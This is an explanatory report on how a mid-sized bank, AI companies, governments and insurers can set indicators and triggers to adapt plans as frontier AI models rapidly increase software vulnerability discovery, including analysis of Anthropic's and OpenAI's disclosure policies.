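A budget that a bank approves in December may be out of date by March, because AI companies now release stronger models every few weeks. Planners in other fields handle such change by deciding beforehand what would make them revise their plans. Their plans include an action to take now, an indicator to watch, a trigger (the indicator value at which the plan changes), and a response that is ready to start.

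### Plans designed to change

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND researchers developed for the US Army as the Cold War ended and past trends stopped being a useful guide. Planners list the assumptions in an existing plan that would force a major change to it if they proved false. They identify what could plausibly make each one false, and choose events or thresholds that would clearly show it weakening. They then define shaping actions, which try to keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

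A bank might assume, for example, that its suppliers will fix serious flaws within a month. That assumption could fail if volunteer maintainers are overloaded or a supplier has stopped supporting an old product. The bank could track how long its suppliers' flaws have gone unfixed. Paying for a maintainer's time would be a shaping action, and working out how to disconnect the product safely would be a hedging action.

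Dewar and colleagues give an example from Shell, which was considering an expensive platform for the Troll gas field off Norway. The plan assumed gas prices would stay high, partly because European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35% of their gas and oil from the Soviet Union. A thaw in relations could end that limit. Shell's planners identified reformers whose rise would signal a thaw, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. Peter Schwartz, who worked on Shell's scenarios, tells the story but doesn't detail what the company did in response.

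In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) add a way to plan several actions in sequence. They draw the options like a metro map, in which each line is an action that ends at a "tipping point", when it no longer meets the plan's goals. Planners must switch to another action before that point, so they have to allow time to prepare it.

Suppose a hospital group has 40 urgent fixes to install each week and could manage 60 with contractors. If the number of fixes grows by 5% a month, contractors will be enough for about eight months. Automated testing would raise the limit much further but takes nine months to set up, so the group has to start now. At 3% growth, contractors would be enough for almost 14 months, and the group could wait nearly five months before deciding. The growth rate is a useful indicator because it affects how soon the group has to decide.

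There is little proof that such plans produce better results. Dewar and colleagues admit that no short-term test can prove a planning method works, and that even watching one plan for years wouldn't be enough without a rival plan to compare it with. Haasnoot and colleagues tested their method on paper, by applying it to a real water management decision in the Rhine delta.

### Four tests for an indicator

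A good indicator behaves differently in different scenarios. The share prices of cyber security companies are a poor indicator because a fall could fit any of the bank's four scenarios. Aldasoro and colleagues found that several of these companies' shares fell sharply relative to the market after Anthropic's April announcement. Many observers thought investors expected AI to make the companies' products obsolete. But demand could also fall because AI had improved customers' own defences, although a more dangerous world might be expected to increase it.

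An indicator also has to move early enough for the planner to act. In the Netherlands, extreme river flows are too rare to reveal a rising flood risk in time, so *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) suggests watching average flows instead. The bank likewise shouldn't wait for costly attacks, which may be rare even when the danger is growing. It can watch its repair time, which would start to rise within weeks. Haasnoot and colleagues note that indicators close to the cause of a change usually move first, but that measures of harm are often more convincing to the people who must act. It therefore makes sense for the bank to watch both kinds.

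The third test is whether people can improve the number without improving what it represents. An AI company can report more findings by paying for more searches, and bank staff can shorten the official repair time by relabelling urgent flaws as minor. Epoch AI made its count of serious flaws more reliable by including only reports from 21 established organisations, which excludes noisy ones from less reputable sources. The count still leaves out unpublished flaws. Anthropic publishes a hash for each finding in its ledger, which prevents it from secretly rewriting a finding later, but it can still choose which findings to report.

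Finally, the indicator must still be able to show change a year from now. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on AISI's Zero Energy network, so neither success rate can rise further. The time and cost of each Zero Energy run can still fall, so they would make better indicators. A planner should also ask who publishes the data and whether they might stop.

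### Six indicators for a bank

This table lists 2027 indicators for the mid-sized bank from the scenarios. The triggers are illustrative, and the bank would need to adjust them to its own records.

| Indicator | Trigger | Prepared response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid flaws found in the same code for $10,000 | Newest model finds twice as many as last year's | Scan all exposed systems and reserve contractors | Computing and reviewers' time | Attackers may find the flaws first |
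| The bank's repair time for urgent flaws | Six weeks | Bring in contractors | Minimum contract fee | A growing backlog |
| Median age of severe flaws that key suppliers haven't fixed | 60 days | Fund repairs or isolate the product | Lost convenience and some wasted money | Exposure that the bank can't patch |
| Newly exploited flaws per quarter in software the bank uses | Twice last year's average | Patch internet-facing systems within 24 hours | More failed updates | A break-in through a known flaw |
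| Access lag on the same attack tests | Under three months | Bring forward work planned for later in the year | Overtime and rushed projects | Attackers get the model before the work is done |
| Urgent updates that break a service | One in 200 | Test on a few machines first | An extra day of exposure | Outages the bank caused itself |

The first two indicators are enough to tell the four scenarios apart. If the newest model finds far more flaws but repair time stays at three weeks, the gain is large and the bank is keeping up. If only repair time rises, the gain is modest and the bank is falling behind. Both triggers would go off in the worst scenario and neither in the mildest. The bank can use the last indicator to check whether the other responses are doing harm. Haasnoot and colleagues also recommend monitoring such side effects.

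The bank should use one catalogue throughout to count exploited flaws. It should include only flaws whose first known attack took place in the quarter being measured, because a catalogue can also grow when its staff catch up on old attacks.

In the scenario with a large gain and defenders falling behind, the bank's repair time rises by half a week every week and reaches the six-week trigger in week 6 of the year. Suppose hiring contractors takes 12 weeks, and they then do just enough work to stop the backlog growing. The table shows how much the outcome depends on the trigger and the preparation.

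| Arrangement | Contractors start | Expected loss in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| No contractors | Never | $33.3 million |
| Trigger at a 12-week repair time | Week 30 | $29.8 million |
| Trigger at a 6-week repair time | Week 18 | $23.8 million |
| Trigger at 6 weeks, contract agreed in advance | Week 10 | $18.2 million |

Agreeing the contract in advance, so that contractors can start within four weeks, saves almost as much as moving the trigger from 12 weeks to six. It also helps if the directors can't agree on a trigger, because a faster response makes up for a later decision.

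The cost of a false alarm determines how sensitive the trigger should be. Without a contract agreed in advance, the six-week trigger reduces the expected loss by $9.5 million in the worst scenario. If the contractors cost $3 million for the rest of the year, the net saving is $6.5 million. If the bank can cancel a false alarm for $1 million, it should call the contractors whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 13%. The bank should require stronger evidence before doing something as costly and hard to reverse as replacing the payment system.

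### Anthropic's head start and its 30-day deadline

When Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, it assumed a large gain in capability, an access lag long enough to be useful, and maintainers who could use that time to fix flaws. The first assumption has held up best. An open-weight model has already matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks, and maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws reported to them. In June, Anthropic forecast that rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months, but it didn't attach a change of plan to the forecast, so the forecast was not a trigger.

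Anthropic will replace its 90-day disclosure limit with shorter ones for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. It aims to publish details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and after 45 days for others, or when a patch comes out, if sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit is seven days, with a possible seven-day extension. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details.

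A 30-day limit makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaws soon, because secrecy then protects users only briefly. It also puts pressure on slow suppliers. But if maintainers are falling behind and attackers would not have found the flaws, the same limit will make unrepaired flaws public. Verizon found that the median owner takes 43 days to install a patch, so the 30-day wait after a patch also looks short.

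Most of the policy's triggers apply to individual flaws. Anthropic promises not to send a project large numbers of reports without first trying to agree on a pace, which should help overloaded maintainers. It also reserves the right to change deadlines in extenuating circumstances. But it doesn't specify an overall fix rate at which it would return to a longer deadline. A reasonable trigger would be a rise in attacks on flaws that became public without a patch, compared with similar flaws that were still secret.

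Anthropic has not always kept to its deadlines. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity counted ten undisclosed findings that had passed 90 days and another 168 that soon would, while the ledger then listed only 27 fixed findings. Garrity complained that the policy's extensions and exceptions made the real deadline hard to determine. The new policy also has exceptions, so outsiders still can't easily tell whether a disclosure is late because Anthropic granted an extension or because it missed its target.

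The change will also distort other people's indicators. The first severe flaws reported under the new rule reach their 30-day limit on 31 January 2027, while the last flaws reported under the old rule reach their 90-day limit on 31 March. If Anthropic reports severe flaws at a steady rate and maintainers fix few of them in time, about twice as many as usual will reach their deadline each week in February and March. A planner who watches public disclosures could mistake the increase for another jump in AI capability.

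### OpenAI's plan after the PHP flaws

OpenAI published its disclosure plan on 21 October, the day PHP's maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security firm Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another firm, Wiz, independently found both. The fact that two teams found the same flaw suggests an attacker could have found it too, which supports acting quickly.

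*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the plan's five stages. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw, build a fix and use leading AI models to look for ways around the fix. Selected organisations then get early notice so that they can prepare protections. Governments join next, followed by a wider group of distributors and operators. After the patch comes out, everyone helps people install it and publishes guidance. Maintainers decide who gets early notice based on an organisation's role in protecting others, the time it needs and its ability to keep the flaw secret.

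The plan assumes a large gain, since OpenAI expects similar findings to "increase sharply in the coming months". It also assumes that the number of emergencies stays manageable. The PHP response took about two months. If one such flaw were found each month, two responses would be under way at any time, but at one a week there would be about nine, competing for many of the same specialists.

OpenAI says the participants would revisit a disclosure date if attackers used the flaw, if it leaked, if a public patch revealed it, or if stalled repairs increased the risk to users. The first three are easy to recognise once they become known. The last needs a numerical threshold, such as a fix being two weeks late, because a maintainer and an impatient partner could easily disagree about whether work has stalled.

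The PHP case shows why the plan needs such triggers. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls much of the process a model of cooperation but reports that the cooperation broke down at release. Companies had to hurry to install the patches, and many sites went offline as a precaution. A mid-sized bank probably wouldn't be among the first to hear of the next such flaw, so its plan should start from public release, with staff on call and a list of the systems that run PHP.

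OpenAI also applied its models to its own software. Its paper *The defender's window is closing* describes assigning more than 250 people to find, check and fix flaws in its systems. OpenAI argues that defenders have a head start but need to act, and it sells the models it recommends for the job. Few banks could spare 250 people, and a bank copying this response would need enough staff to fix the flaws the models found.

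### Advice from governments

The UK's NCSC based its spring advice on an expected "patch wave", a rush of software updates as companies with early access to AI models repaired their products. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the agency told security teams to start with devices at the edge of their networks and work inwards. National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’* reports that it also recommended automatic updates wherever possible, and replacing or otherwise protecting systems too old to receive them. Computer Weekly reports that the advice applied to organisations of every size.

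This advice suits a large gain in vulnerability discovery if suppliers keep up and customers have to install the patches. It would help less if suppliers fell behind, because customers would have no patches to install. The NCSC did give one trigger, telling organisations to respond immediately if attackers are already using a critical flaw. In December, after AISI's Zero Energy results, it changed its general advice and urged organisations to install patches within hours. That was a sensible reaction to new evidence, but the NCSC had not published a threshold in advance, so nobody outside the agency could have prepared for the change.

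On 22 June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) asked leaders to take five steps: connect fewer systems to the outside world, patch faster, deal with old systems, tighten access controls, and rehearse for incidents. The agencies expected AI to transform attack and defence within months, so their advice assumes a large gain, although the steps would help in all four scenarios. Four days earlier, New Zealand's NCSC had told network defenders in *Frontier AI* (2026) that effective security controls were still the best protection.

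The Five Eyes agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months and told leaders to be ready to adapt, but they did not say what should trigger a change or when to review plans. A bank can take the five steps now and set its own numerical triggers. For instance, it might replace an old system early if the supplier leaves a severe flaw unfixed for 60 days.

### Supervisors and insurers

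In May, the G7 promised to share information, map the risks, identify good practices and prepare the financial sector. Aldasoro and colleagues summarise these commitments but mention no threshold for stronger action. Mapping the risks is useful in every scenario, but the maps could quickly go out of date if nobody has decided when to update them.

Aldasoro and colleagues suggest more demanding preparations for the financial system. Supervisors could run exercises in which attackers break in through a supplier's software and move much faster than usual. They could also develop standard ways to design extreme scenarios, and encourage operators of important payment systems to help test new AI models before release. These proposals best fit the worst of the bank's scenarios. Aldasoro and colleagues think the medium-term risk depends on who has access to the best tools, on the computing power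 to run them and on economic incentives. Supervisors could track the access lag and the price of a successful simulated attack as indicators of the first two.

Insurers worry more about one event that hits thousands of customers at once than about the number of flaws. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. The scenario does not depend on AI, so an insurer can use it without taking a side in the dispute. Most cyber policies last a year, so insurers can change their prices or exclusions at each renewal.

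Some insurers already use exact triggers. In January 2023 the British insurer Beazley arranged a $45 million catastrophe bond that covers it when claims from a single cyber event exceed $300 million. Investors lose money if that happens, so the contract has to define the event carefully. Such a trigger works well for deciding who pays, but it can't give early warning because it is met only after the damage has happened.

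### Who decides that a trigger was reached

People who dispute the facts about AI will probably also dispute whether a trigger has been reached. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 97. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629. The share fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number unfixed tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. If the trigger were simply "maintainers are falling behind", both sides could cite these figures as support.

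Dewar and colleagues had a similar problem with the assumption that the US Army would remain the main force for keeping peace in the world. They considered whether United Nations interventions would show that this was changing. One intervention would prove little, and they thought even seven in a row might not settle the matter, so someone would have to judge how many were enough.

The simplest remedy is to write down each trigger's exact calculation, its data source and the date someone will check it. For example, the trigger could be three months in which new reports outnumber fixes by more than two to one. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week while maintainers fixed about 23, which would clearly have met that trigger. People can still dispute the measure, but they are more likely to agree on it before they know which side it will favour.

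It also helps if the person who checks the trigger has no stake in the result. The Dutch government's flood programme gave this job to a Signal Group of ten experts from several research institutes. One of the group's first warnings was that sea levels might rise faster than the plan assumed. In response, the programme ordered more research but did not yet change its construction plans. Some catastrophe bonds also rely on an outside party to check the trigger. One sponsored by the reinsurer Hannover Re pays out after a long cloud outage, as measured by the specialist firm Parametrix.

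Planners can also decide in advance whose judgment counts. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about a flaw's severity, Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's rating unless there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw. This settles many disputes quickly, but it gives maintainers a reason to rate flaws lower, since moving one from "high" to "medium" gains them 15 days. A bank's board could similarly let the prepared response begin automatically unless a majority votes to stop it.

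Weak signals are enough to justify cheap actions such as research and preparation, while expensive actions need stronger ones. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest calling a trend strong if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time, and weak if chance would do so up to 25% of the time. Even a strict standard gives false alarms when there are many indicators to watch. If six independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm every quarter, there is a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

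Requiring agreement between indicators reduces this problem. Suppose three independent indicators each give a false alarm in 10% of quarters and miss a real change 20% of the time. If the bank acts only when at least two of them agree, false alarms fall to about 3% and missed changes to about 10%. The benefit is smaller if the indicators share a source, as two counts drawn from the CVE catalogue would.

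Triggers can also miss events that nobody thought to watch for. A bank tracking flaws and repair times in June would have had no warning of the US order that led Anthropic to switch off its best models. Dewar and colleagues recommend hedging immediately against changes that could come as a surprise. The bank could keep a second supplier's model ready and review the whole plan every quarter, even if no indicator has reached its trigger.
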